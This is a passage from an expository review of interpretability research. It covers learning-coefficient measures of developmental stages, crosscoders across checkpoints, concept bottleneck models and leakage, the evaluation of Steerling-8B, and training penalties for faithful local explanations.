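Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated λ throughout the training of a similar model, which had two layers of attention and no MLPs. They treated each plateau in the curve as the boundary between two stages, then looked for what had changed in each stage:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
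|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one alone |
| 900–6,500 | To predict common sequences of three or four tokens, using their positions |
| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token, in certain attention heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it, using "induction heads" |
| After 17,000 | Nothing identified |

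Training runs with other random starting points divided into similar stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists the last stage as distinct, but nobody has yet determined its main changes.

The match in the other four stages is encouraging, but it depended heavily on earlier research. Hoogland and colleagues chose this type of model because others had already found induction heads in it, so they knew which changes to look for, and the coefficient showed only when those changes happened. They accept that someone still has to interpret each change the coefficient detects, and they expect only large changes to show up as separate stages.

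A version of the coefficient that measures parts of a network gives more detail. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applied it to individual attention heads in two-layer models of the same kind.

### Complexity is not legibility

λ measures the effective complexity of a solution, which is different from how well people can understand it. A table that stores the answer to every addition problem is complex by this standard, but anyone can see how it works. The method based on circles needs less information, yet it took expert work to decipher.

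Two networks can have the same λ even if only one is readable. For example, one can rotate a transformer's residual stream, much as Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of units, without changing the outputs. Leaving aside some rescaling, λ doesn't change either, because rotation preserves volume. But the rotation mixes all the channels, so a circuit with nine edges could end up with thousands.

A falling λ does not mean that a network is getting better. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from examples. Late in training, λ fell sharply while the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. They suspect that λ fell partly because many weights in the rescaling steps shrank to zero, which left the output dependent on a handful of channels.

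λ does seem to track how far a network can be compressed. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested this on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models with 154 public checkpoints each. They rounded the weights to a limited set of values and found the smallest set that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the size of that set grew closely in line with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Theory predicts such a link because a more tightly constrained solution needs its weights specified more precisely. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values, which nobody knows for large transformers.

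### A test against a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) made the most direct comparison between λ and a mechanism in a larger model, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets. They first found, without using λ, a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. Deleting the part of the circuit's activations that tracks open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

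Ji and colleagues then found that the standard sampling method moved each weight by several times its typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained solution. A penalty strong enough to prevent this made the estimate uninformative about the model. The team instead moved one component at a time and kept only samples that preserved the predictions.

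This finding makes the result on compression harder to interpret. Rounding weights until the loss rises by 0.5 is also a large change, so the two measures may agree partly because both reflect how the loss behaves well away from the trained weights.

When the samples were kept close, removing components with a higher λ in the final model tended to do more damage (rank correlation 0.64). The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, although Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit for such text.

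Counting constrained directions looks less promising as a way to detect changes during training. Ji and colleagues counted the constrained directions in each component at all 154 checkpoints and compared changes in this count with changes in the damage from removing the component. The typical correlation was 0.47 for components outside the circuit but only 0.09 for those inside it. They attribute the low correlation inside the circuit to components growing stronger along directions that the data had already constrained, which does not raise the count.

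A simpler quantity, the average steepness of the loss around the weights, correlated better with importance, at 0.56 inside the circuit. But much of this correlation reflected a trend shared by the whole model. The correlation across all components was 0.51, and it was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues compared each component's steepness with the importance of a typical component instead of its own.

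### Matching features across checkpoints

λ gives no description of what has formed. Sparse autoencoders can provide one, but if researchers train a separate one on each checkpoint, feature 300 in one has no connection to feature 300 in the next. A crosscoder avoids this by covering all the checkpoints at once. For each token, it calculates one shared set of feature activations, then rebuilds every checkpoint's activations from them. Each feature has its own direction at each checkpoint, and the length of that direction shows how strongly the feature is present. A feature whose length is near zero until step 1,000 and then grows has formed at about that point.

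In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints of each. Most features that training produced began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of those persisted. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000. Hoogland and colleagues saw the same order in a model about 2,000 times smaller.

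More complex features also tended to peak later in training. A language model's complexity ratings for 100 features had a correlation of 0.31 with when the features peaked, so complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in timing. Another group of features was already present at random initialization, so finding a feature in a trained network doesn't show that training created it.

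Nor does it show that the model uses the feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, addressed this with a measure called RelIE (relative indirect effect). They estimated how much removing a feature would push the model away from the grammatically correct word, then compared checkpoints:

RelIE at one checkpoint = |effect at that checkpoint| ÷ the sum of |effect| over the checkpoints compared

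In Pythia-1B, a feature for plural nouns that describe people, such as "students", scored 0.02 after 1 billion training tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion, so the model relied on it most at the middle checkpoint. Because the score ignores the sign of each effect, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another can look equally important at both.

Pythia-1B's accuracy on the grammar tests rose from about 50% to over 90% by 4 billion tokens and levelled off, but its features kept changing. The model relied early on on detectors for particular word fragments, such as "-ans", and later more on detectors for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, detectors for single languages gave way to ones shared across languages, though less so for Hindi and Arabic.

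In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) use sparse autoencoders and report that features for particular subjects appear at identifiable points in training and at particular model sizes.

Crosscoders are easier to use after a training run than during it. A crosscoder has to be extended or retrained to include a new checkpoint, and Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints by looking for jumps in accuracy and activations. Their crosscoder for three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model took about 12 hours to train on one GPU. They expect difficulties with models above 7 billion parameters, and they found that features from early checkpoints were generally harder for people to interpret.

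### When the output lags behind

Researchers often date a new ability by the first checkpoint that gives the right answers. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be misleading, because training also has to shape the readout, the final matrix that turns a language model's last internal state into a score for every token. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 scored "is" higher than "are". Applying the readout from the end of training to the same internal state made "are" score higher.

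A crosscoder fitted to the readout's weights instead of to activations needs no text. In Pythia models of three sizes, this method showed that the readout reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, around when Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. By then, a simple classifier could already determine from the internal states of Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, though the models' outputs didn't yet reflect the difference.

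Such classifiers need to be checked against an untrained network. Ji et al. could predict bracket nesting depth from Pythia-1B's activations with an R² of 0.864 before the model had any training. He et al. therefore also ran their classifiers at step 0 to see what was detectable from the start.

In small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned, faster readout learning closed the gap between internal state and output sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A builder who compares two training recipes by their models' early outputs may therefore pick the one whose readout develops faster, even if the other recipe's model has learned just as much.

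## Whether predictions pass through named concepts

Training a network to be sparse or modular does not determine what its neurons will represent, so researchers have to find that out afterwards. A designer can instead decide in advance what the units in one layer should represent and make every prediction pass through that layer, which is called a concept bottleneck. Researchers can tell from the architecture whether a network has a concept bottleneck, but they have to examine the trained network to tell whether its units represent the concepts they are named after.

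### Grading X-rays through ten concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes networks trained to grade knee arthritis. One part of each network takes an X-ray and scores ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other part predicts the grade from those ten scores alone. A builder can adapt almost any network this way by resizing one layer to have one neuron per concept and adding a loss that ties each neuron to its concept.

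Suppose, to simplify, that there are two concepts and the second part calculates:

severity = 0.4 + 1.2 × bone spurs + 0.8 × joint narrowing

If the first part scores bone spurs at 1 and narrowing at 0.5, the predicted severity is 2.0. A radiologist who sees that the "spur" is a flaw in the image can set that score to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.8. Koh and colleagues call this correction an intervention. It shows how the prediction depends on the concept, not what would happen to a patient whose spur was removed.

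Training uses two losses. The concept loss compares the concept scores with labels that people provided, and the task loss compares the final prediction with the right answer. In joint training, the network minimises both at once:

total loss = task loss + λ × sum of the concept losses

The builder can also train the two parts separately. The second part then learns either from the true concept labels or from the predictions of the trained first part.

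Koh and colleagues tried all three methods on the X-rays and on photographs of 200 species of bird, with 112 attributes such as wing colour as the concepts:

| Training method | Error in X-ray grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second part learns from true labels | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Second part learns from predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
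| Ordinary network, no bottleneck on concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck lowered accuracy somewhat on the birds but not on the X-rays. The 9.3% is the error rate of simple classifiers that predicted the attributes from the ordinary network's activations. That is nearly three times the bottleneck's error rate, so a builder can't count on finding the concepts later in a network that wasn't trained to represent them.

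### Leakage

Joint training made the network noticeably better at identifying species but barely changed its accuracy on attributes. In the second method, the second part of the network could already adapt to errors in the predicted concepts, but this didn't help. Joint training also lets the concept scores themselves change to suit the task, and for the birds λ was only 0.01. The improvement may therefore be partly due to leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named after.

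Suppose the bone spur unit gives 0.90 for younger patients with spurs and 0.97 for older ones. After rounding to yes or no, every answer is right, so concept accuracy is perfect. But the second part of the model can use the difference to infer age, even though age is not a listed concept. A radiologist who corrects the unit to exactly 1 also erases this information about age, so the prediction may change for a reason unrelated to bone spurs.

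*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes damage both to what people can conclude from the concepts and to the effect of interventions. The two proposed remedies it lists are training the two parts separately and passing on only a yes or no for each concept. A yes or no removes the difference between values such as 0.90 and 0.97, but it also discards genuine uncertainty about whether a blurred shape is a spur.

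### Steerling-8B

Ten concepts may be enough to grade a knee, but a language model has to write about many more subjects. Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, scaled the idea up in Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training and defines four measures of whether the design works.

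The training text has more than a trillion tokens, too many for people to label, so a language model tagged 44 million short passages and a program grouped the tags into a library of concepts. The library has 33,732 entries, including some labels for tone and similar properties. A smaller model then used the library to label all the training text, passage by passage.

The concept module sits between the last layer and the readout. It splits the final internal state, h, into three parts:

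h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

For the named part, the module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies the concept's own direction by it, and adds up the results. The unnamed part works the same way with about 101,000 further concepts, whose meanings are left to training. The residual is whatever remains. Because the readout only multiplies and adds, the score of every candidate token splits in the same way:

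score of a token = named part + unnamed part + residual part

This split is always exact because the residual is defined as h minus the other two parts. It would be exact even if the concept directions were random, so its exactness proves little. Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large residual would make the split "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

They therefore added three losses to the usual text-prediction loss. One trains the named concepts to match the labels, another trains the unnamed concepts to represent what the named ones leave out, and a third discourages overlap between the two. They also removed the residual at random during training so that the model would rely on it less.

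Madsen and colleagues explain that when predictions depend on the model's own concept activations, training can push extra information into those activations. To limit this leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's predicted concepts with the labels. The replacement rate was 100% early on, fell to 50% by the end of pretraining, and reached zero during a further 150 billion tokens of "mid-training". The safeguard was therefore weakest at the end of training, when the model's weights reached their final values.

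### The four measures

**Concept loss** measures how well the module detects the named concepts in new text. The labels say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the module's activations for the individual tokens have to be combined:

chance that the concept occurs = 1 − (1 − k₁) × (1 − k₂) × … × (1 − kₙ)

If two tokens have activations of 0.5 and 0.2 and the rest have 0, the chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. The loss penalises low chances for present concepts and high chances for absent ones, averaged over all concepts, so lower is better.

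**Independence loss** measures overlap between the named and unnamed parts. It is based on the squared covariances between them, so it is zero when they have no linear relationship, even if they are related in other ways. It also depends on scale, so halving every value in the unnamed part would cut the loss to a quarter without separating the two any better.

**Concept contribution** is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts rather than the residual:

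contribution = (|named| + |unnamed|) ÷ (|named| + |unnamed| + |residual|)

Suppose the score for "goal" is 6, made up of 2 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and −1 from the residual. The contribution is (2 + 5) ÷ (2 + 5 + 1) = 0.875. Madsen and colleagues average this over many predictions.

**Known concept alignment** checks whether a concept promotes words that fit its meaning. A program finds the tokens whose scores the concept's direction raises most. A language model then compares these tokens with the concept's name and description and rates the match from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (unambiguous). The measure is the average rating over a random sample of concepts.

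### Predicting the large model from small ones

Madsen and colleagues compared four families of models. Two predict tokens from left to right, one with the concept module and one without. The other two fill in blocks of masked tokens, as Steerling-8B does, again with and without the module. Each family covered four levels of training compute, with several model sizes at each level, and the experiment spanned three orders of magnitude of compute.

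All four measures improved with compute in both families that had the module. Madsen and colleagues fitted curves to the small models of Steerling's type and extended them to 8 billion parameters. They made one forecast from total compute and another from model size and amount of training text:

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from size and text | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
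| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| Validation loss (predicting new text) | Lower | 2.25 | 2.61 | 2.72 |

The forecasts for contribution and alignment were fairly close, though contribution was 0.876 instead of the forecast 0.915, which made the residual's share nearly 50% larger than forecast. Madsen and colleagues highlight that the model's independence loss was lower than forecast, but this is true only of the forecast from compute. The loss was two and a half times what the other forecast predicted, and that forecast had fitted the small models better.

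Mid-training also removed the residual three times as often and revised the independence loss, so the final figures only loosely test the forecasts. At the end of pretraining, contribution was 0.851, alignment was 3.73 and independence loss was 1.91.

Among the small models, increasing model size mainly improved concept loss and independence loss, while adding text mainly improved alignment, so no single way of dividing a compute budget between size and text is best for all the measures.

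Madsen and colleagues claim that the module imposes only a small, fixed cost on how well models predict text, rather than one that grows with scale. Their estimates of the loss that each family would approach with unlimited compute are too uncertain to settle this:

| Family | Estimated limit of the loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right, ordinary | 1.86 | 1.52 to 1.93 |
| Left-to-right, with concepts | 1.19 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
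| Block-filling, ordinary | 2.66 | 1.95 to 2.84 |
| Block-filling, with concepts | 1.94 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

These figures imply that adding concepts would eventually make models better, which is hard to believe. The curves are probably too steep because the smallest models did badly: the module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model, but only 4% at 8 billion. At 8 billion parameters, the comparisons are with other developers' models, which lack the module but also differ in data and training compute. A small fixed loss in performance is plausible, but these data can't rule out one that grows.

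### What happened during the run

Madsen and colleagues measured Steerling-8B after every 50 billion tokens of pretraining. Although the measures had improved from smaller models to larger ones, three of them got worse during this run. Concept loss fell early and then rose gradually. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run, then rose sharply in the final third to about 2.7. Only contribution improved, from 0.62 to 0.85.

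They traced the rise in independence loss to two schedules that coincided. As training progressed, they hid more of the text from the model and replaced fewer of the predicted concepts with labels. Their smaller trial runs had shown no such problem. They noticed the rise at the time but let the run continue because they expected it to correct itself.

The measures also did not detect a problem with controlling the model through its concepts. If predictions depend on a concept, adding its direction to the model's internal state should make the model write about it. In a late checkpoint this often failed for less common concepts, and roughly a third never activated at any strength Madsen and colleagues tried. Where it worked, the text became less fluent. Asking for the concept in the prompt gave a better balance of relevance and fluency, scoring 1.16 out of 2 compared with 1.02 for adding the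 direction. Training the model to respond to added concepts during mid-training raised the latter score to 1.15. Contribution was already 0.85 before this training, so a high contribution doesn't guarantee that people can control the model through its concepts.

### Are better scores better understanding?

Guide Labs built the model, chose the measures and has a commercial interest in the approach, so it matters how easily a model could score well without becoming clearer to people.

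Concept loss and independence loss are two of the training losses, calculated on new text. Good values show that the training generalised, but they don't show whether anyone understands the model better.

The concept loss of 0.002 is also little evidence that Steerling-8B detects concepts well. The loss is averaged over tens of thousands of concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. When Madsen and colleagues tested the model that labels the text, it assigned about eight concepts per passage. A model that made no use of the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would have a concept loss of about 0.0023. This is a rough estimate, and it doesn't mean that Steerling-8B detects concepts badly.

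A score such as AUC, which rewards ranking present concepts above absent ones, would be more informative. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, used it on a far smaller model built like Steerling and found that it predicted its concepts accurately. (Two of Steerling's developers gave feedback on their paper.)

Concept contribution has a more basic problem, because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. All four of these invented cases give the token the same total score:

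| Named | Unnamed | Residual | Total score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 6 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 2 | −1 | 6 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 7 | −1 | 6 | 0.875 |
| 20 | −15 | 1 | 6 | 0.97 |

In the third case, the contribution is as high as in the second, even though no named concept affects the prediction. The last case scores highest only because two large parts mostly cancel out. A builder who wants to know how much of a prediction comes from named concepts should report the named part separately.

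Barbiero and colleagues found that about 500 of Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts, or 1.5%, accounted for nearly all the directions in which the named part of the prediction could change. That would make the model easier to inspect than if all of them mattered, although 500 is still too many for a person to follow. But the calculation left out the unnamed concepts, so the result doesn't show how much of the whole prediction comes from the named ones.

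Alignment is the most independent of the four measures, since no pretraining loss trained it directly. Mid-training added a loss that pushes each concept towards its characteristic words, but alignment rose only from 3.73 to 3.77. Alignment would still miss leakage, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. The concept's strongest tokens could all be sports words, and a judge who saw only those would give it a 5.

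The judge is also a language model, rating names that another language model wrote. Two models might agree on a name that means little to people. Madsen and colleagues ran a human study to address this. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually common in passages with that label:

lift = how often the word appears in the concept's passages ÷ how often it appears in all passages

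If "goalkeeper" makes up 0.2% of the words in passages about football and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 20.

Nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts, without seeing the names, and tried to name the concepts themselves. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases, a borderline one in 27% and none in 17%. Eight people then rated how well different names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from:

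| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Language model | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the library | 2.08 |

This is good evidence that the names are meaningful, although it covers only 34 concepts. It is weaker evidence about Steerling-8B, because the word lists came from the labelled text and the result would have been the same if the model had never been trained. The study tests whether the library makes sense to people, but doesn't test whether the model's concepts match it.

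### Does the model put things in the same order as people?

A model can get a concept wrong even when it closely matches the scores people gave for that concept. *The Standard Interpretable Model* sets out a theory of what makes a model interpretable to a person with a fixed vocabulary and limited time. The theory requires the model to use each concept as the person does, to base its output only on those concepts, and to combine them in a way the person can follow. For each requirement, Barbiero and colleagues define a penalty that is zero when a model meets it.

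The penalty for misusing a concept depends on order rather than exact scores. Suppose a person scores the roundness of three objects, and two models do the same:

| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Average error | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.90 | | |
| Model A | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1 of 3 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0 of 3 |

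Model A has a much smaller error, but it rates the first object rounder than the second, contrary to the person's judgment. Barbiero and colleagues found the same pattern in a small experiment. An ordinary network trained to match the scores had the lowest average error but put the most pairs in the wrong order. Adding the penalty to the loss reduced the number of reversals, and an architecture designed to preserve the order had the fewest.

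The experiment shows that the two measures can disagree, but not how often they would in practice, because the inputs were single numbers with randomly assigned scores. Order isn't always the better guide, because a reversal like Model A's may be noise if people can't reliably tell 0.50 from 0.52.

A test with images was closer to real use, because builders often use vision-language models to label concepts instead of paying people. Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a handwritten digit in steadily deeper red, and asked three such models which of two copies was redder. The models often disagreed with one another and with the true order, and two of them could change their answer when the images swapped places. The model with the most errors apparently encoded the order correctly but failed to report it, since matching its internal representation of each image to reference images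 sorted by redness recovered the order perfectly.

The penalty for depending on anything other than the concepts can be tracked during training. With one concept and one output, it compares the direction of change in the input that most affects the concept with the direction that most affects the output:

penalty = 1 − cos²(angle between the two directions)

The penalty is 0 if the directions coincide, 0.25 if they are 30 degrees apart, and 1 if they are 90 degrees apart. With several concepts, the penalty is the share of the output's directions of change that no combination of the concepts can account for.

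Barbiero and colleagues added this penalty to the loss of a network with two inputs and four training examples, but applied it at only one point. For about 1,000 epochs, the penalty at that point stayed close to that of an ordinary network, then fell to about the level of a true bottleneck, where it is zero by design. Away from that point, the output still depended on things other than the concept. Developers who track the penalty therefore need to check it at many inputs, including ones unlike the training data.

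A bottleneck with leakage can pass both tests. Its dependence penalty is zero because the output depends only on the concept units, even if those units carry other information. The bone spur unit that gives 0.90 to younger patients and 0.97 to older ones still scores every knee with spurs above every knee without, so there are no reversals. The test of order doesn't restrict how the model ranks cases that people score the same, so those rankings can contain leaked information.

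Barbiero and colleagues also tried to build language models that meet the requirements. They trained several small ones on children's stories, using 623 concepts. The model that could use only named concepts did much worse than an ordinary model. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about each token, was more than ten times as high. Adding a residual closed most of the gap.

In their preferred design, the named concepts learn to predict the text on their own, and the residual then learns to correct the result without affecting them. This model had the lowest perplexity of the interpretable ones. With the residual switched off, it did about as badly as the model that had only named concepts, so most of its ability to predict text came from information outside the named concepts. A larger library of named concepts might carry more of that information. A builder could run the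 same test on Steerling-8B by switching off both the unnamed concepts and the residual, to measure directly how much the model can do with named concepts alone.

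## Whether simple explanations of the network are accurate and stable

A builder who can't list the right concepts in advance can instead check whether a simpler model describes the network's behaviour. One small decision tree may approximate a whole network, as in tree regularization, but simple models usually fit better over a small range of inputs. A local explanation is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to the network's outputs around one input, so each input has its own explanation. For a network that prices houses, the explanation near one house might be that each extra room adds $20,000 and each extra mile from the centre subtracts $5,000.

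LIME, one of the most popular tools for explaining a network simply, makes many slightly altered copies of an input, runs the network on each and fits a linear model to the results. Researchers normally apply it to trained networks, but they can also include the two usual scores for such explanations, fidelity and stability, in the training loss.

### Two scores and an example

Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, define both scores over a neighbourhood of an input x, which is a random spread of points near it. Here f is the network, g is the explanation fitted at x, and e(x) is the list of that explanation's coefficients:

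fidelity error = average over nearby points x′ of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

instability = average over nearby points x′ of |e(x) − e(x′)|²

They call these simply fidelity and stability, although lower is better for both.

Suppose a network computes x², and the neighbourhood of any point consists of that point and the points 1 below and 1 above it. Around x = 2, the best-fitting line has a slope of 4:

| Nearby point | Network's output | Line fitted at 2 | Squared error | Slope of the line fitted at this point | Squared difference from 4 |
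|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.67 | 0.44 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.67 | 0.11 | 6 | 4 |
| Average | | | 0.22 | | 2.67 |

The line is fairly accurate, but the explanation changes quickly from one point to the next.

The fidelity and stability scores both depend heavily on the size of the neighbourhood and the scale of the network's outputs, neither of which has anything to do with understanding. If the neighbours are 0.1 away instead of 1, the fidelity error falls ten thousandfold and the instability a hundredfold. If the outputs are ten times as large, both increase a hundredfold. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same neighbourhood and the same output scale.

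The terms also vary between papers. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses "stability" to mean that LIME gives similar explanations when rerun on the same input with new random samples. It calls the comparison of explanations for neighbouring inputs "regularity" and bases it on the angle between the two lists of coefficients, which stays the same if all the outputs are multiplied by ten.

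### ExpO: turning fidelity into a penalty

Plumb and colleagues' method, ExpO, trains a network to be easy to explain. For each training input, the program:

1. samples points around the input;
2. runs the network on them;
3. fits a linear model to the outputs by least squares;
4. adds the linear model's average squared error to the loss.

total loss = average over training inputs of (prediction loss + γ × fidelity error)

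The setting γ determines how much weight the explanation gets. Least-squares fitting is smooth, so gradients can pass through it to the network's weights, which is impossible with a decision tree. In the example, the line is too low at 1 and 3 and too high at 2, so gradient descent moves the network's outputs down at 1 and 3 and up at 2 until they lie on a line. If the data follow a curve, the prediction loss opposes this change.

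Plumb and colleagues tested this on seven regression datasets, with between 392 and 515,345 examples, and on the records of 9,104 hospital patients. The penalty fits its own linear model, so they checked the results with two separate tools: LIME, and MAPLE, which learns its neighbourhoods from the data. These are some of the LIME results on test data, with the ordinary network first and the ExpO network second:

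| Dataset | Prediction error | Fidelity error | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Wine quality | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.033 → 0.0025 | 0.0013 → 0.00007 |
| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| Release years of songs | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.037 → 0.0017 |

Across the regression datasets, many scores improved by more than half. Prediction error fell significantly on three datasets and stayed about the same on the rest. Standard penalties on weight size had very little effect on either score, so smaller weights alone don't explain the improvement.

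The results for hospital patients are harder to interpret. The network predicted whether each patient would die in hospital by giving each outcome a score and choosing the higher one. Accuracy was 83.4% with ExpO and 83.0% without it, and LIME's fidelity error for one of the scores fell from 0.182 to 0.051. But halving both scores would reduce the fidelity error slightly more, to a quarter, without changing any prediction. Smaller scores can't be the whole explanation, because they would have reduced MAPLE's fidelity error by the same proportion, and it fell only by about half. Dividing the errors by the spread of the scores would make the comparison fairer.

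The method also needs more computation as the number of features grows. The program has to sample at least as many points as there are features, since otherwise a linear model can fit them perfectly and the penalty is zero. The time for each fit grows with the cube of the number of features. A version that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It improved the explanations less on average and lowered accuracy on the hospital data to 82.0%.

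### Using the explanations to change a prediction

Plumb and colleagues also tested the explanations on people, which few studies of training penalties do. They asked 60 crowdworkers to raise a predicted house price to a target range by changing one feature at a time. At each step, participants saw the explanation's estimate of how much each change would add to the price. Participants worked with an ordinary network and an ExpO network side by side, starting from the same house.

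The researchers excluded six participants with extremely long rounds. The remaining 54 needed 8.00 steps on average to reach the target with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one. Of these participants, 28 found the ExpO network's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the ordinary network's, and 15 had no preference. Most of those who preferred the ordinary network said they could reach the target quickly. They had probably benefited from its errors, since an unexpectedly large jump in price sometimes landed in the right range.

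This is good evidence that fidelity helps people predict the effect of small changes, even when the network has been trained for fidelity. But the task was close to the definition of fidelity, so the network trained for it unsurprisingly did better. Nobody did the task without explanations, so we can't tell whether the explanations helped or whether a more linear network is just easier to steer by trial and error. The researchers also hid the names of the features to stop participants from using what they knew about houses, so participants couldn't notice when a price was based on a bad reason.

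### Building the explanation into the network

ExpO works with any architecture but needs a separate tool to produce the explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, had instead designed a network that produces its own:

output = θ₁(x) × h₁(x) + θ₂(x) × h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x) × hₖ(x)

Each h is a feature, which can be an ordinary input or a concept that the network learns. Each θ is a coefficient, which another part of the network calculates separately for every input. The concepts don't need to be labeled, unlike those in a concept bottleneck. People interpret a learned concept by looking at the examples that activate it most.

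Writing a network's output as coefficients times inputs does not guarantee that the coefficients show how the output changes. A network that computes x² as x × x has a coefficient of 2 at x = 2, but its output there rises at a rate of 4. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore penalise the gap between the coefficients and the true rate of change, which is 2 in this example. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% at its strongest setting.

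Their measure of stability uses the worst nearby point instead of the average:

worst-case instability = the largest value, over nearby points x′, of |θ(x) − θ(x′)| ÷ |h(x) − h(x′)|

An average can look good even if the explanation changes completely for a few inputs, but this measure would reveal those changes if the search finds those inputs. The researchers also tested whether the coefficients showed which features mattered by setting coefficients to zero and recording how far the predicted probability fell. This test is easier for their network than for others, because removing a feature from a sum changes the total by exactly that feature's reported contribution.

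Plumb and colleagues compared a self-explaining network with an ExpO network on breast cancer data and found the self-explaining network much less accurate. When they strengthened the ExpO penalty until the two were about equally accurate, LIME explained the ExpO network better than the self-explaining one. They then evaluated the self-explaining network with its own explanations instead of LIME's and called the results "generally comparable", but its fidelity error was about 100 times lower than LIME's on the ExpO network, and its instability was about 90 times higher. Which network is easier to explain therefore depends on whether the builder cares more about fidelity or stability.

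Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d’Alché-Buc (2021), in *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, avoid restricting the predictor by training a second model next to it. In their system, FLINT, an interpreter reads some of the predictor's hidden layers, turns them into 24 to 36 attributes and classifies the image with a linear model. Extra losses push the interpreter to match the predictor's output, to use few attributes for any one image, and to keep enough information to reconstruct the image. Fidelity here is the share of test images for which both models choose the same class:

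| Images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, FLINT predictor | Accuracy, FLINT interpreter | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Clothing | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| Small photographs | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 93.2% |
| Sketches | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 90.8% |

Joint training barely changed the predictor's accuracy. But for 8.5% of the clothing images, the interpreter explains a class that the predictor did not choose. Even when both choose the same class, they may reach it in different ways, because their final layers differ. Parekh and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee complete faithfulness, and suggest using the interpreter to make the decisions if faithfulness matters most. Doing so would lower accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on clothing and by less than one point on the other datasets.

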